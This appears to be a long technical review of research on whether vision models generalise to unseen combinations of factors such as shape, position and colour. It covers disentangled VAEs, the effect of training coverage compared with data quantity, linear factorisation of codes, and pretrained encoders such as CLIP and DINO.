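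All the models passed the first condition and failed the other two. How well a model separated the factors affected only how it failed. When asked for a square on the right, models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while models with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape they had seen there. On Shapes3D, the researchers withheld oblong objects in half the colours, and the models replaced the missing combination with a familiar one.

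Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder alone, with the true factor values as its code. It too failed to draw the withheld combinations. Even a perfect code is therefore not enough for drawing unseen combinations, although Schott and colleagues found it enough for reading out factor values.

Another possibility was that redrawing a picture does not require a model to treat factors separately, so the researchers designed a task that does. The model receives two pictures and an instruction, such as "shape", and must draw the first picture with the shape of the second. The codes became highly disentangled, but the pattern of success and failure stayed the same. Reconstruction error on the withheld pictures was about 7 times the training error in recombination to range and about 600 times in extrapolation.

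### Encoder or decoder

A model may draw an unseen picture badly because its encoder gives the picture the wrong code or because its decoder draws the right code wrongly. Montero, Bowers and colleagues separated these two causes in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) by looking at the codes. They used the two-picture task again and withheld squares on the right (dSprites), pills in blue and purple shades (Shapes3D) and cylinders in half of the arm's vertical positions (MPI3D).

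The encoders encoded the unseen pictures incorrectly. On dSprites and Shapes3D, the codes of these pictures shifted so far that they overlapped the codes of pictures seen in training. The shift was smaller on MPI3D. The reconstructed objects mostly had the right position or colour but the wrong shape, such as an ellipse instead of a square or a sphere instead of a pill.

Two further experiments showed that the decoder was not the only cause. In one, the researchers trained the same encoders on labels, without a decoder, to output the factor values, and the encoders got the same combinations wrong. In the other, they trained a complete model on the full dataset, froze its decoder and retrained only the encoder without the withheld combinations. The model still failed, and the error had to come from the encoder because the decoder had already been trained on every combination.

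*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) independently tested new combinations of shape and size. On a scale where guessing scores 0%, a readout on β-VAE codes scored 89% on dSprites, 99.9% on Shapes3D and 91% on MPI3D for naming both factors in ordinary test pictures. On withheld combinations, it scored 0%, 15% and 2%. The factor that failed differed between datasets. On dSprites the readout did no better than guessing on shape but scored 62% on size, while on MPI3D it scored 89% on shape and only 4% on size.

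Tonnaer found that the encoder of another VAE, trained with limited information about how pictures transform, often placed unseen combinations sensibly even when its decoder could not draw them, so failures do not always come from the encoder. The choice of factors may explain why the results differ, since some pairs are much harder than others.

### Factors that share pixels

All the failures Montero and colleagues found involved an object's shape combined with its position or colour. They call such pairs *interactive* because both factors affect the same pixels. The floor and wall colours in Shapes3D are not interactive, because each affects a different part of the picture.

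They repeated the two-picture task with non-interactive pairs, withholding certain combinations of floor and wall colour on Shapes3D, and cylinders and spheres with the salmon background on MPI3D. The models now put the unseen pictures in the right place and redrew them correctly. This directly supports Schott and colleagues' explanation for the high composition scores on Shapes3D. It also shows that models can combine shape with another factor in unseen pairings, as long as the two do not overlap.

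CascadeVAE, which has separate discrete codes for categories, still failed to put a familiar shape in a new place, so the difficulty with shape is probably not just that it is a category rather than a quantity. A simpler experiment also suggests that the problem lies in the interaction between shape and position. The spatial broadcast decoder, which was designed to help with positions, worked when the only shape was a circle and the researchers withheld the middle of the canvas during training. It failed when they added squares and withheld only those from the middle.

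### When factors go together in training

Most of the methods assume that the factors vary independently in the training data. In real data they are often correlated, as people's height and foot length are. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which they had correlated a pair of factors. In one version of Shapes3D, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles.

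The models mixed up the two factors. One number in the code typically followed the common trend, with size and angle increasing together, and a second number recorded departures from it. The researchers scored how hard each pair of factors was to separate. With the strongest correlation, size and angle scored 0.38, against 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. With no correlation, size and angle scored 0.08. The effect was much smaller on MPI3D (0.20 against 0.16) and dSprites (0.17 against 0.13).

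Träuble and colleagues also proved that the training objective favours codes that mix correlated factors. A VAE's fixed distribution over codes treats the numbers in the code as independent. If each number stood for one factor, the model would assign probability to every combination of size and angle, including those that never occur, and would fit the data less well than a model that mixes the two. The proof assumes smoothly varying factors, but the same reasoning applies to composition splits, which make factors dependent by removing combinations. Training on these splits therefore discourages models from learning the disentangled codes that the splits are meant to test.

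Two remedies helped separate the factors. With only 100 labelled pictures, a linear correction cut the score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of pictures that differ in one factor often gave perfect DCI scores, whatever the correlation between factors. But separating factors on the training pictures does not solve the benchmark. Ada-GVAE, which trains on such pairs, scored −3.3% on the composition split of MPI3D.

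Labels alone do not solve the problem either. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) gave each factor its own labelled part of the code and penalised any information shared between the parts. This lowered performance, because parts that represent correlated factors correctly must share information. Penalising only the information the parts still share once the factor's value is known made the codes robust to changes in the correlation at test time.

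A mixed code can also generalise. Träuble and colleagues gave one model pictures of large objects at small viewing angles, which had practically no chance of appearing in training, and it reconstructed them correctly. In its code, the lines of equal size and equal angle formed a tilted grid, and the new pictures extended the grid beyond the training data. A readout can easily correct for the tilt, so placing unseen pictures correctly in the code matters more than giving each factor its own number. However, this was only one model, chosen for its high DCI score. Size and viewing angle also probably overlap less than shape and position, since the walls and floor show the angle.

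### A colour new to the readout or to the encoder

The clearest evidence that disentanglement helps comes from *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues trained 1,080 VAEs on a million simulated pictures of a three-jointed robot finger beside a cube in one of eight colours. They then trained readouts on the frozen codes to see whether an unfamiliar cube colour made the other factors harder to read. They tested the readouts first with a colour that was new to the readout but not to the encoder, and then with pictures that were new to both.

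| Readout trained on | Tested on | New to the encoder? | Does disentanglement reduce the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 colour | the other 7 colours | no | yes |
| 4 colours at one end of the hue range | the 4 at the other end | no | yes |
| every other colour | the 4 in between | no | yes |
| all 8 colours | 4 new colours | yes | somewhat |
| all 8 colours | 1,809 photographs of the real robot | yes | hardly |

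In the first three tests, readouts on highly disentangled codes made very small errors in almost every case. The benefit was large for readouts built from decision trees, which look at one number of the code at a time, and mild for neural networks, which can separate factors that are mixed together in the code. If colour has its own number, a readout for the cube's position can ignore that number, so a new colour doesn't affect its prediction.

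The benefit mostly disappeared when the encoder was given unfamiliar pictures. Adding random noise to the encoder's input during training helped with these pictures, though it made no difference in the first three tests. With noise, the readouts located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of the cube's range on each axis.

The benchmark of Schott and colleagues is the harder kind, because its encoders are not trained on the test combinations or values. This largely explains why the studies seem to conflict. A readout on a disentangled code works well on new combinations of code values, but only if the encoder produces the right values.

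### Separate only inside the training support

A model can have a perfectly disentangled code on every training picture and still fail on a new combination. For example, a hypothetical encoder could store a template for each shape at each position it has seen. For each picture, it finds the best-matching template and writes that template's shape into one number and its position into another. Its DCI score on the training pictures is 1. If it then receives a square on the right, where it has seen only hearts and ellipses, the closest template might be an ellipse in the same place. In that case the code becomes "ellipse, right", and the readout receives an ordinary code and outputs "ellipse". Montero and colleagues observed this kind of substitution.

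The training objective depends only on training pictures, so it doesn't rule out such an encoder. Schott and colleagues make the same point about the theory behind SlowVAE and PCL. The theory guarantees that these methods find the true factors, but only for pictures distributed like the training data.

The same reasoning explains why these methods do not beat ordinary supervised networks. A supervised network already outputs a code with one number per factor, and the labels enforce the separation directly. Disentangling methods are designed to learn the same code from less information, so there is no obvious reason for their codes to work better on unseen pictures.

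Changing what each part of the code represents may help more than separating the factors further. Slot Attention is a model that divides its code into slots and assigns each object in a picture to one of them. It can redraw pills in withheld colours and hearts at withheld rotations, according to *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024). VAEs failed on pairs of this interactive kind. Using a separate network for each factor, which divides the weights instead of the code, also raised accuracy on unseen combinations.

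Studies of everyday photographs are more favourable to disentanglement. They test new pairs of an attribute and an object, such as a wet dog after training on wet cats and dry dogs. *FlowComposer* (2026) reports that removing the part of such a model that separates attribute from object clearly lowered its scores on every dataset. It also reports that separating the two too aggressively can discard useful information. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports that Abbasi and colleagues (2024) compared models trained to match pictures with captions and found that those with more disentangled codes did better on unseen pairs. This is a correlation across finished models, like the 0.63 in the 2021 benchmark, so it does not show that disentanglement caused the better scores.

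Researchers still disagree about how to read this evidence. *Support Operation Factorization* (August 2026) cites Montero and Schott for the view that even well-disentangled codes fail on new combinations, while *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (August 2026) describes the relationship between disentanglement and such generalisation as unclear.

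## Does more training data help, or only more kinds of combination?

If a network's internal code is reliable only for the kinds of picture it trained on, more training pictures might help. An experimenter can add pictures of combinations already in the training set, such as red squares in new positions, or of combinations it lacks, such as its first red heart. Only the second kind of addition raises the *coverage*, the share of all possible combinations that occurs in training. The number of pictures and the coverage usually rise together, so most experiments cannot show which one helps. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the two separately in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*

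### A grid of two factors

Their design has two settings, n and k. The researchers choose two factors and take n values of each, spread evenly over its range. In training, each value occurs with exactly k values of the other factor. All the other pairs go to the test. With n = 3 and k = 2, a grid of colours and shapes looks like this:

| | square | ellipse | heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | seen | seen | unseen |
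| **green** | unseen | seen | seen |
| **blue** | seen | unseen | seen |

Training covers nk of the n² pairs of values, or k/n of them, here 67%. Other properties, such as position, vary freely, and the researchers choose the number of pictures per pair separately. Every value occurs equally often, unlike in the uneven composition split of Schott and colleagues. Each test picture shows two values that never occurred together in training (c = 1 on the compositional similarity index).

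The researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, with one classifier for each of the two factors. Their datasets included dSprites, Shapes3D, coloured handwritten digits, rendered animals against various backgrounds, and FunnySprites, a set of abstract outlines they drew themselves. From dSprites they used only the hearts, because squares and ellipses look the same at more than one angle.

They scored each network by its average accuracy over the two factors on unseen pairs, and they kept whichever version of the network did best on the test pictures. Camposampiero and colleagues found that this choice raised scores by about nine points in their own tests of pairs. The high scores in these experiments are therefore somewhat inflated, but the low ones are still solid evidence of failure.

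### One factor holds and the other collapses

With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks scored close to 100% on familiar pairs. On unseen pairs, accuracy fell fairly little for at least one factor in each dataset, by between 3 points (orientation in FunnySprites) and 17 points (object colour in Shapes3D). It fell far more for other factors, by up to 95 points. Accuracy on the handwritten digits fell by about 78 points.

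Some of these scores are worse than guessing among three values, which is right 33% of the time. A drop of 78 points from near 100% leaves about 22%, and a drop of 95 points leaves about 5%. A network can do this badly only if something in the picture leads it to a wrong answer. In the grid above, no red object in training is a heart, so a network can learn to rule out hearts whenever it detects red. The one-factor networks of Camposampiero and colleagues could have learned the same shortcut.

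### More pictures of the same combinations

Uselis and colleagues tested the effect of quantity alone by increasing the number of training pictures from 7,500 to 30,000 on Shapes3D and the coloured digits, and to as many as 120,000 on dSprites and FunnySprites. Accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on unseen pairs than on familiar ones.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it appears because it used n = 3 and k = 1. With k = 1, red objects might always be squares, green ones ellipses and blue ones hearts. The colour and shape labels then carry the same information, and nothing in the training set shows which refers to colour and which to shape. If both classifiers learn the same rule, which the matching labels make more likely, they might label a red heart "red, square" or "blue, heart", and one of the two labels is wrong either way. Their average accuracy on unseen pairs then cannot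 exceed 50%, however many pictures the network trains on.

On Shapes3D the increase was probably also smaller than fourfold. Uselis and colleagues list size and object colour as the two factors for this dataset. Each pair of size and colour values has 10 × 10 × 4 × 15 = 6,000 distinct pictures, so three pairs provide only 18,000, and a training set of 30,000 must contain repeats.

A repeat on MPI3D, the robot-arm photographs, is a fairer test because it used k = 2, where the training pictures do separate the two factors. More pictures of the same pairs did not improve accuracy on unseen pairs there either. In another comparison, a Vision Transformer trained on 60,000 FunnySprites pictures scored 66.0% on unseen pairs, and one trained on 120,000 scored 57.3%. The researchers mark the larger run as a variant, so the two runs may differ in more than the number of pictures.

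More training pictures do help up to a point. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, added training pictures until accuracy on unseen pairs stopped rising, before starting their main experiments. This took 3,400 pictures for one dataset and 70,000 for another. After that, only changing the combinations could raise accuracy further.

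Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, found a similar plateau in models that answer questions about pictures, such as whether a scene contains a rubber cylinder. They withheld 29 pairs of properties, one at a time, from both the training pictures and the training questions. With more training data, the models generally improved on the withheld pairs but remained 5 to 6 points worse on them than on familiar pairs.

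### More combinations

Raising n or k, by contrast, improved accuracy on unseen pairs in the experiments of Uselis and colleagues. The clearest numbers come from the coloured digits, where each network trained on 60,000 pictures:

| Dataset | Pairs seen per value | Coverage | ResNet-50 on unseen pairs | Vision Transformer on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 40% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
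| coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 80% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| FunnySprites | 13 of 14 | 93% | 80.1% | 66.0% |

Doubling the coverage raised the ResNet-50's score by 29 points without adding images. The Vision Transformer also improved as coverage rose. In Uselis and colleagues' table, it scores five points higher than the ResNet-50 on the digits at 40% coverage, although they say that none of the Vision Transformer settings they tried beat the ResNet-50.

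Across their datasets, the researchers describe three phases:

| Coverage | Can a readout trained on all pairs recover the factors? | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| below 10% | poorly (under 80%) | no better than chance |
| 25% to 75% | yes (100%) | 60% to 80% |
| above 75% | yes | above 90% on most datasets |

FunnySprites is an exception, with only 80% accuracy at 93% coverage. In the middle phase, the network's representation contains both factors, but a readout fitted only to the training pairs cannot reliably recover them for unseen pairs.

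Accuracy on unseen pairs also rose when the researchers increased n and kept k fixed, although this lowers coverage. With k = 2, for example, going from three values to ten raises the number of training pairs from 6 to 20 but cuts coverage from 67% to 20%. The number of different values and pairs therefore seems to matter as well as coverage.

Five years earlier, Madan and colleagues had found that training on more combinations improves accuracy on unseen ones. Their networks had to identify both an object and the camera's viewing direction. The datasets included photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and photorealistic street scenes with five car models. For a fixed test set, they held out a few object-viewpoint pairs, with each object and each viewpoint appearing in exactly one pair. They then trained networks on increasing shares of the remaining pairs, keeping the total number of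 pictures constant, so each pair had fewer pictures as the share grew. Accuracy rose substantially on the unseen pairs and fell somewhat on the familiar ones.

Madan and colleagues added pairs to the training set in order, starting with the angles closest to the withheld ones. Accuracy on unseen pairs kept rising, even though each addition was less similar to the test pictures than the one before. The benefit of a larger share of pairs therefore doesn't seem to come only from a better chance that the training set shows a car from nearly the same angle as the withheld one.

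As training covered more combinations, units in the last convolutional layer became more specialised. A unit might respond to one car model from every angle, or to one angle whatever the car. Two separate networks, one for the object and one for the viewpoint, specialised more than a shared network and did much better on unseen pairs. Separate networks still beat an enlarged shared network with eight times as many units, so size does not explain the advantage. Madan and colleagues point out that the link between specialisation and accuracy is only a correlation.

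Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that models lost 7 to 14 points on withheld pairs when the two properties allowed only 6 combinations, but almost nothing when they allowed 16 or more. The larger grids all involved colour, which may simply be an easy property, so the researchers also varied the number of combinations using only colour and shape, from 4 to 24. The loss again shrank as the number grew. Withholding one pair from a grid of 6 still leaves 83% coverage, which is further evidence that high coverage is not enough when a grid is small.

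Poor vision does not fully explain why models do worse on unseen combinations after less diverse training. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reports that a question-answering model given the true properties of every object, instead of a picture, also did notably worse on unseen combinations when its training set was less diverse. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) and *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) report that image generators also benefit more from training on new combinations than on extra pictures.

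### Codes that add up

Uselis and colleagues also looked at what changes inside a network as coverage rises. They found that its code comes closer to a *linear factorisation*, in which the code of a picture is the sum of one vector for each factor value. If u stands for the colour vectors and v for the shape vectors, then

code(red heart) = u(red) + v(heart)

This is a looser requirement than disentanglement, because colour and shape can affect the same numbers, provided that their effects add.

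Addition makes it possible to work out the code of an unseen picture from pictures in the training set. In the 3-by-3 grid, the red heart is missing, but

code(red ellipse) − code(green ellipse) + code(green heart)
= [u(red) + v(ellipse)] − [u(green) + v(ellipse)] + [u(green) + v(heart)]
= u(red) + v(heart)

If the rows and columns are numbered from 1 to 3, (1,3) = (1,2) − (2,2) + (2,3). The ellipse and the green cancel out, and all three pairs on the right occur in training.

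A linear readout's scores are weighted sums of the code plus a constant, so they follow the same arithmetic. If its score for "heart" is −1 for both ellipses and +1 for the green heart, its score for the red heart is −1 − (−1) + 1 = +1, which is correct. If the scores are instead −3 for the red ellipse, −1 for the green ellipse and +1 for the green heart, the readout is still right on all three training pictures, but its score for the red heart is −3 − (−1) + 1 = −1, which is wrong. A factorised code therefore makes the right answer possible, but the readout must also score the same shape alike in every colour.

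Uselis and colleagues avoid this problem by first solving for the separate vectors and then building the readout from them. They prove that k = 2 is enough for a linear readout to classify every unseen pair correctly, on these assumptions:

- The codes follow the sum exactly, for unseen pairs as well as familiar ones.
- The vectors for the two factors are almost all independent of each other. Formally, the 2n vectors together span 2n − 1 dimensions.
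- Each training pair has the same number of pictures, and the remaining factors vary evenly within each pair.

The proof treats the training pairs as 2n equations for 2n unknown vectors, with a single solution. But one equation is redundant, because the codes of the pairs (1,1), (2,2), …, (n,n) have the same sum as those of (1,2), (2,3), …, (n,1). The solution is therefore not unique, since adding any fixed vector to all the colours and subtracting it from all the shapes leaves every training code unchanged. This also leaves the code of every unseen pair unchanged, so the conclusion still holds.

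The second assumption can fail in practice. If a network arranges ten sizes along a line, their vectors are not independent, and Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes more likely as n grows. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, so a readout may still work when it fails.

The first assumption is far more demanding. The encoder has to place a red heart correctly in its representation space even though its training data contained none, and the encoders of Montero and colleagues failed at this step. Uselis and colleagues found a strong linear factorisation in networks trained from scratch only when coverage exceeded about 75%. With ten values per factor, two pairs per value amount to 20% coverage, which is enough for a readout on a perfectly factorised code. A network that also had to learn the code scored only 66% on the coloured digits at 40% coverage. The proposition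 therefore establishes how little data a readout needs once a suitable encoder exists, but not how to obtain that encoder.

The measurements also do not prove that factorisation causes the better scores. The researchers measured how well the sum fits using pictures of all pairs, including the unseen ones, so their measure has the same weakness as the disentanglement scores of Schott and colleagues.

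### When the pairs fall into separate blocks

The arithmetic also needs a chain of training pairs that leads from the colour to the shape. In the chain for the red heart, red occurs with the ellipse, the ellipse with green, and green with the heart. The following grid has four values per factor, and each still occurs with two partners, but the chain breaks:

| | square | ellipse | heart | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
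| **red** | seen | seen | unseen | unseen |
| **green** | seen | seen | unseen | unseen |
| **blue** | unseen | unseen | seen | seen |
| **yellow** | unseen | unseen | seen | seen |

In training, red appears only with the square and the ellipse, and those shapes appear only in red and green, so adding and subtracting training codes cannot give the code for a red heart. Adding any vector s to the codes for red and green and subtracting it from those for the square and the ellipse leaves all eight training codes unchanged, but shifts u(red) + v(heart) by s. The training codes therefore place no limit on where a red heart should lie.

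This grid and the one Uselis and colleagues use for n = 4 both have k = 2 and 50% coverage, so neither number distinguishes them. The proposition holds for their design because it always forms one connected ring, which has one more link than it needs to stay connected. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, gives the minimum for I factors with n values each as 1 + I(n − 1) combinations. That is 19 of 100 for two factors with ten values each, and 64 of ten million for seven such factors.

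Errors accumulate in minimal designs, however. With n = 10 and k = 2, the chain to the most distant unseen pair runs through nine training codes. If each code deviates from the exact sum by a small independent error, the error in the result is about √9 = 3 times as large. Extra pairs shorten the chains and let errors average out, which may be partly why real networks benefit from far more pairs than the minimum.

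The composition splits of Schott and colleagues are connected. On the robot arm, training includes every position of one joint when the other is near the start of its range. A factorised code for any unseen pose (a, b) would therefore be (a, 0) + (0, b) − (0, 0), which combines the codes of three training poses. The training set contained enough for a factorised code to succeed, so the low scores mean that the networks did not learn one. That may be because the two joints interact, so a simple sum describes the camera image poorly.

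### Reports of success from scale

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) appear to contradict all this in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They conclude that ordinary networks generalise to new combinations if the data and the network are large enough. However, they tested multilayer perceptrons on artificial tasks rather than images.

Each task is a small function that turns one list of numbers, x, into another, y. The function's weights come from adding at most K matrices, called modules, in varying proportions from a library of M. The trained network receives x and a description of the chosen modules and must produce y. The researchers withheld up to 99.9% of the tasks from training and measured R² on the withheld tasks. R² rose with the number of possible tasks and, when there were enough tasks, with the size of the network. The number of training tasks needed for an R²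 above 95% grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Redhardt and colleagues scale up the data by adding new tasks, which are new combinations of modules. They also draw fresh values of x throughout training, so no task runs short of examples. Uselis and colleagues would call adding these tasks an increase in diversity.

Their networks also receive a description of the task, whereas a vision model has to find the factors in the pixels. This difference matters less than one might expect, because in one version the description consisted only of worked examples, from which the network had to infer the modules, and it still reached an R² of 97% on withheld tasks. But none of the versions involves anything like shape and position, which change the same pixels in an image.

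The number of parts in each combination probably explains more. If each task uses six of 16 modules, there are 8,008 possible tasks, ignoring the proportions, and each pair of modules occurs in 1,001 of them. If experimenters withhold 99% of the tasks at random, each pair still occurs in about ten training tasks. In a grid of two factors, every withheld combination is an unseen pair. Coverage of 1% in the six-module design can therefore be an easier test than 60% in the two-factor grid. Vision networks in the benchmark of Camposampiero and colleagues also did much better on Shapes3D and dSprites once every pair had appeared in training.

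*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that, on tasks made of sequences of steps, accuracy declined as the pairs of steps in the test differed more from those in training. It warns that many reported successes may be artefacts of benchmark design.

Redhardt and colleagues report that scale fails when the training tasks have certain gaps. Scores dropped when some modules never occurred or occurred only rarely, and when the training tasks split into groups with no modules in common, as in the grid with separate blocks. They also prove that a network can represent the whole family of tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, far fewer than it would need to memorise every task. The proof does not guarantee that training will find this solution, and they leave that question open.

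In both studies, then, new combinations matter more than further examples of old ones. Collecting more real-world data usually adds some of both, but new combinations appear slowly. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) shows that researchers can make small language datasets more diverse without enlarging them, by varying the sentence structures. Researchers cannot control web collections in this way. Uselis and colleagues examined the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pictures, and found that most adjective-noun pairs never occur in them. Even plausible pairs, such as "melted apple", are rare or missing.

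## Do models pretrained on large image collections do better?

Web image collections lack most combinations, but they contain far more kinds of object, lighting and pose than any controlled dataset. A network trained on such a collection may already have learned what a larger or rotated object looks like. It might need only a few labelled pictures to learn how a controlled dataset numbers its sizes and angles. Researchers test this either by fine-tuning the whole network on the controlled dataset or by freezing it and training only a readout on its features.

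### ImageNet and the 2021 benchmark

Schott and colleagues fine-tuned three networks pretrained to classify the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two ResNets had trained on the full collection, with about 21,000 categories, and the DenseNet on the common subset with 1,000. For comparison, they also trained the same architectures from random weights. The table gives R² scores on the extrapolation split, in percent. The dSprites column is for the version with angles below 90 degrees.

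| Network | Starting weights | MPI3D photographs | MPI3D crude renderings | Shapes3D | CelebGlow | dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | random | 22.0 | 14.9 | 62.8 | 48.6 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 54.1 | 11.2 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 68.2 |
| ResNet-101 | random | 20.7 | 9.8 | 67.8 | 49.1 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 41.6 | 5.6 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 77.9 |
| DenseNet | random | 7.0 | 4.0 | 48.5 | 49.8 | 73.8 |
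| DenseNet | ImageNet | 38.9 | 34.3 | 53.2 | 59.6 | −420.5 |

On the photographs of the robot arm, pretraining raised all three scores by 21 to 32 points, well beyond the variation between runs. Schott and colleagues mention this gain in the main text but not in the abstract. The abstract's claim that all models struggle still holds, because no pretrained network solved the task, but it is too strong if read to mean that pretraining made no difference.

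Better prediction of the familiar factors could explain the whole gain from pretraining, so the gain does not show that pretrained networks extrapolate. A network that predicted every familiar value perfectly, and predicted the last trained value in place of every unfamiliar one, would average 78% over all seven factors. It would score only 29% on camera height and on background colour, because each is unfamiliar in nearly half of the test pictures and one step is half the range. The pretrained ResNet-50 averages only 54% over the seven factors.

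The ResNets fit the expectation that pretraining on photographs helps most with photographs. They gained nothing on the crude renderings of the same arm and lost 17 and 33 points on Shapes3D. The DenseNet does not fit, because it gained about as much on the renderings as on the photographs.

The way Shapes3D numbers its hues may explain part of the loss there. A network that correctly places the withheld violet and pink between blue and red will predict labels that are too low, and pretraining on photographs could make this more likely. This is a guess, because the published scores are not broken down by factor.

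Fine-tuning was also unstable for one network. On the random split of the robot photographs, the pretrained DenseNet averaged 44.0% with a standard deviation of 79.0, consistent with two runs near 100% and one near −68%. Its average of −420.5% on dSprites must also include at least one very poor run. With only three runs per network, one such run can hide a real gain from pretraining.

### Unseen combinations after fine-tuning

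Pretraining changed the scores less consistently on the composition split. On the photographs of the arm, ResNet-101 gained 11 points and DenseNet gained 5, while ResNet-50 lost 2.5. On CelebGlow and the original dSprites, with all 40 angles, all three pretrained networks scored 2 to 14 points lower than the same networks trained from scratch.

The 2025 benchmark gave a similar result. Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-101, a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121 pretrained on the 1,000-category version of ImageNet. These networks generally did worse on unseen combinations than networks trained from scratch. The effect of pretraining is harder to isolate here than in the paired rows from 2021, because the benchmark compares families of networks, and the family trained from scratch includes newer designs such as ConvNeXt.

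The two benchmarks therefore conflict less than they seem to. The large gains in 2021 were on unseen values in photographs of the arm, while the 2025 finding is about unseen combinations, averaged over several datasets.

Pretraining on ImageNet may do harm because it trains networks to name objects. The name should be the same wherever the object is and however large it is, so the network has little need to keep an exact record of position or size. Schott and colleagues also froze the pretrained networks and trained only the last layer. This gave consistently worse results, as one would expect if the pretrained representations lack some of the information needed to predict the factors.

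### Frozen encoders: CLIP and DINO

Newer encoders train on other tasks. CLIP, from OpenAI, learns to match pictures with their captions. DINO and its successor DINOv2 learn to give similar codes to different crops and alterations of the same picture, without using labels or captions. Uselis and colleagues froze these three encoders and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, trained readouts on their codes using some pairs of factor values, and tested the readouts on the other pairs.

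The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a readout with two hidden layers on unseen pairs in FunnySprites, the set of abstract outlines. The columns give the share of pairs used to train the readout.

| Frozen encoder | 25% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 55 | 65 | 75 | 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 67 | 80 | 88 | 92 |
| Vision Transformer, DINOv2 | 70 | 83 | 91 | 95 |
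| Vision Transformer, CLIP | 64 | 74 | 79 | 84 |

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 80% on this dataset at 93% coverage, so the advantage of pretraining ranges from 2 points for ImageNet to 15 for DINOv2. Uselis and colleagues report that every pretrained encoder consistently beat the network trained from scratch. They base this on results pooled across several datasets, using the best type of readout for each encoder. With a linear readout, CLIP reaches 76% on this dataset and the ImageNet network 79%, both slightly below the network trained from scratch.

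Coverage still matters for every encoder. DINOv2 gains 25 points between the first column and the last, and at 25% coverage it scores 10 points lower than the network trained from scratch did at 93%.

Uselis and colleagues also tested whether the frozen codes are linearly factorised, meaning that a picture's code is the sum of one vector per factor value. They solved for the vectors using only two pairs per value, which is enough if the factorisation is perfect, and classified new pictures by comparing their codes with these vectors. In each dataset, the best encoder identified at least one factor with more than 90% accuracy, but none was always right.

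CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on size, shape and orientation. The difference may come from their training. CLIP learns from captions, which often name colours but rarely give an exact angle, while DINOv2 learns to give similar codes to differently coloured versions of a picture. But DINOv2 also trains on crops that change an object's apparent size, and it still handles size well, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

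### What a code needs for a readout to transfer

CLIP can classify pictures without any further training. Its text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a person" into a vector, and the picture's score is the inner product of this vector with the picture's code. The same vector has to work for a person with a cat on their lap, which is common in photographs, and for a person sitting on a giant cat, which is not. The three researchers' 2026 follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, works out what the codes must look like for this to succeed. It sets three requirements for an encoder and the linear readouts trained on it:

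- *Divisibility*: for every combination of factor values, some code exists that the readout would classify as that combination.
- *Transferability*: a readout trained on any allowed set of combinations classifies all combinations correctly.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different allowed sets assign the same probabilities to the same picture.

Uselis and colleagues prove that an encoder that meets all three conditions must have linearly factorised codes, with orthogonal directions for different factors. For example, the step from red to blue must be perpendicular to the step from square to heart. The proof covers factors with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss.

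A small example shows why the right angle matters. Suppose an encoder gives each picture a code of two numbers:

| | square | heart |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| **blue** | (2, 0) | (4, 1) |

These codes follow the sum exactly, because changing red to blue always adds (2, 0) and changing a square to a heart always adds (2, 1). A colour readout trains on every combination except the blue square. When a straight line can separate the two classes, gradient descent moves towards the line that leaves the widest gap between them. The red point nearest to the blue heart is the red heart, so the line runs halfway between those two points, where the first number is 3. The blue square's first number is 2, so the readout classifies it as red.

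If changing a square to a heart added (0, 1) instead, the two steps would be perpendicular. The line would run where the first number is 1, and the readout would correctly classify the blue square as blue.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Stability forces every training code to lie exactly at the edge of the gap, so the readout's score for colour cannot depend on shape. Changing one factor must then shift the code by the same vector every time, and the readout's weights for that factor point along this vector. The vectors for different factors are orthogonal because the weights for colour must not respond to a change of shape.

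The theorem allows two kinds of training set. One contains just over half of all combinations, chosen in any way. The other contains one starting combination and, for each factor, another that differs from it only in that factor. The reverse also holds in this setting, so linear and orthogonal codes are enough to meet all three requirements.

The word "requires" in the paper's title overstates what a user would need in practice. If changing a square to a heart added (0.2, 1) in the example, the steps would not be quite perpendicular, but the readouts for colour and shape would still classify the missing combination correctly, whichever three of the four combinations they were trained on. The theorem gets exact orthogonality by assuming that every retraining gives identical probabilities, which Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealisation. Like the 2025 proof about readouts, the theorem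 does not explain how an encoder comes to have such codes.

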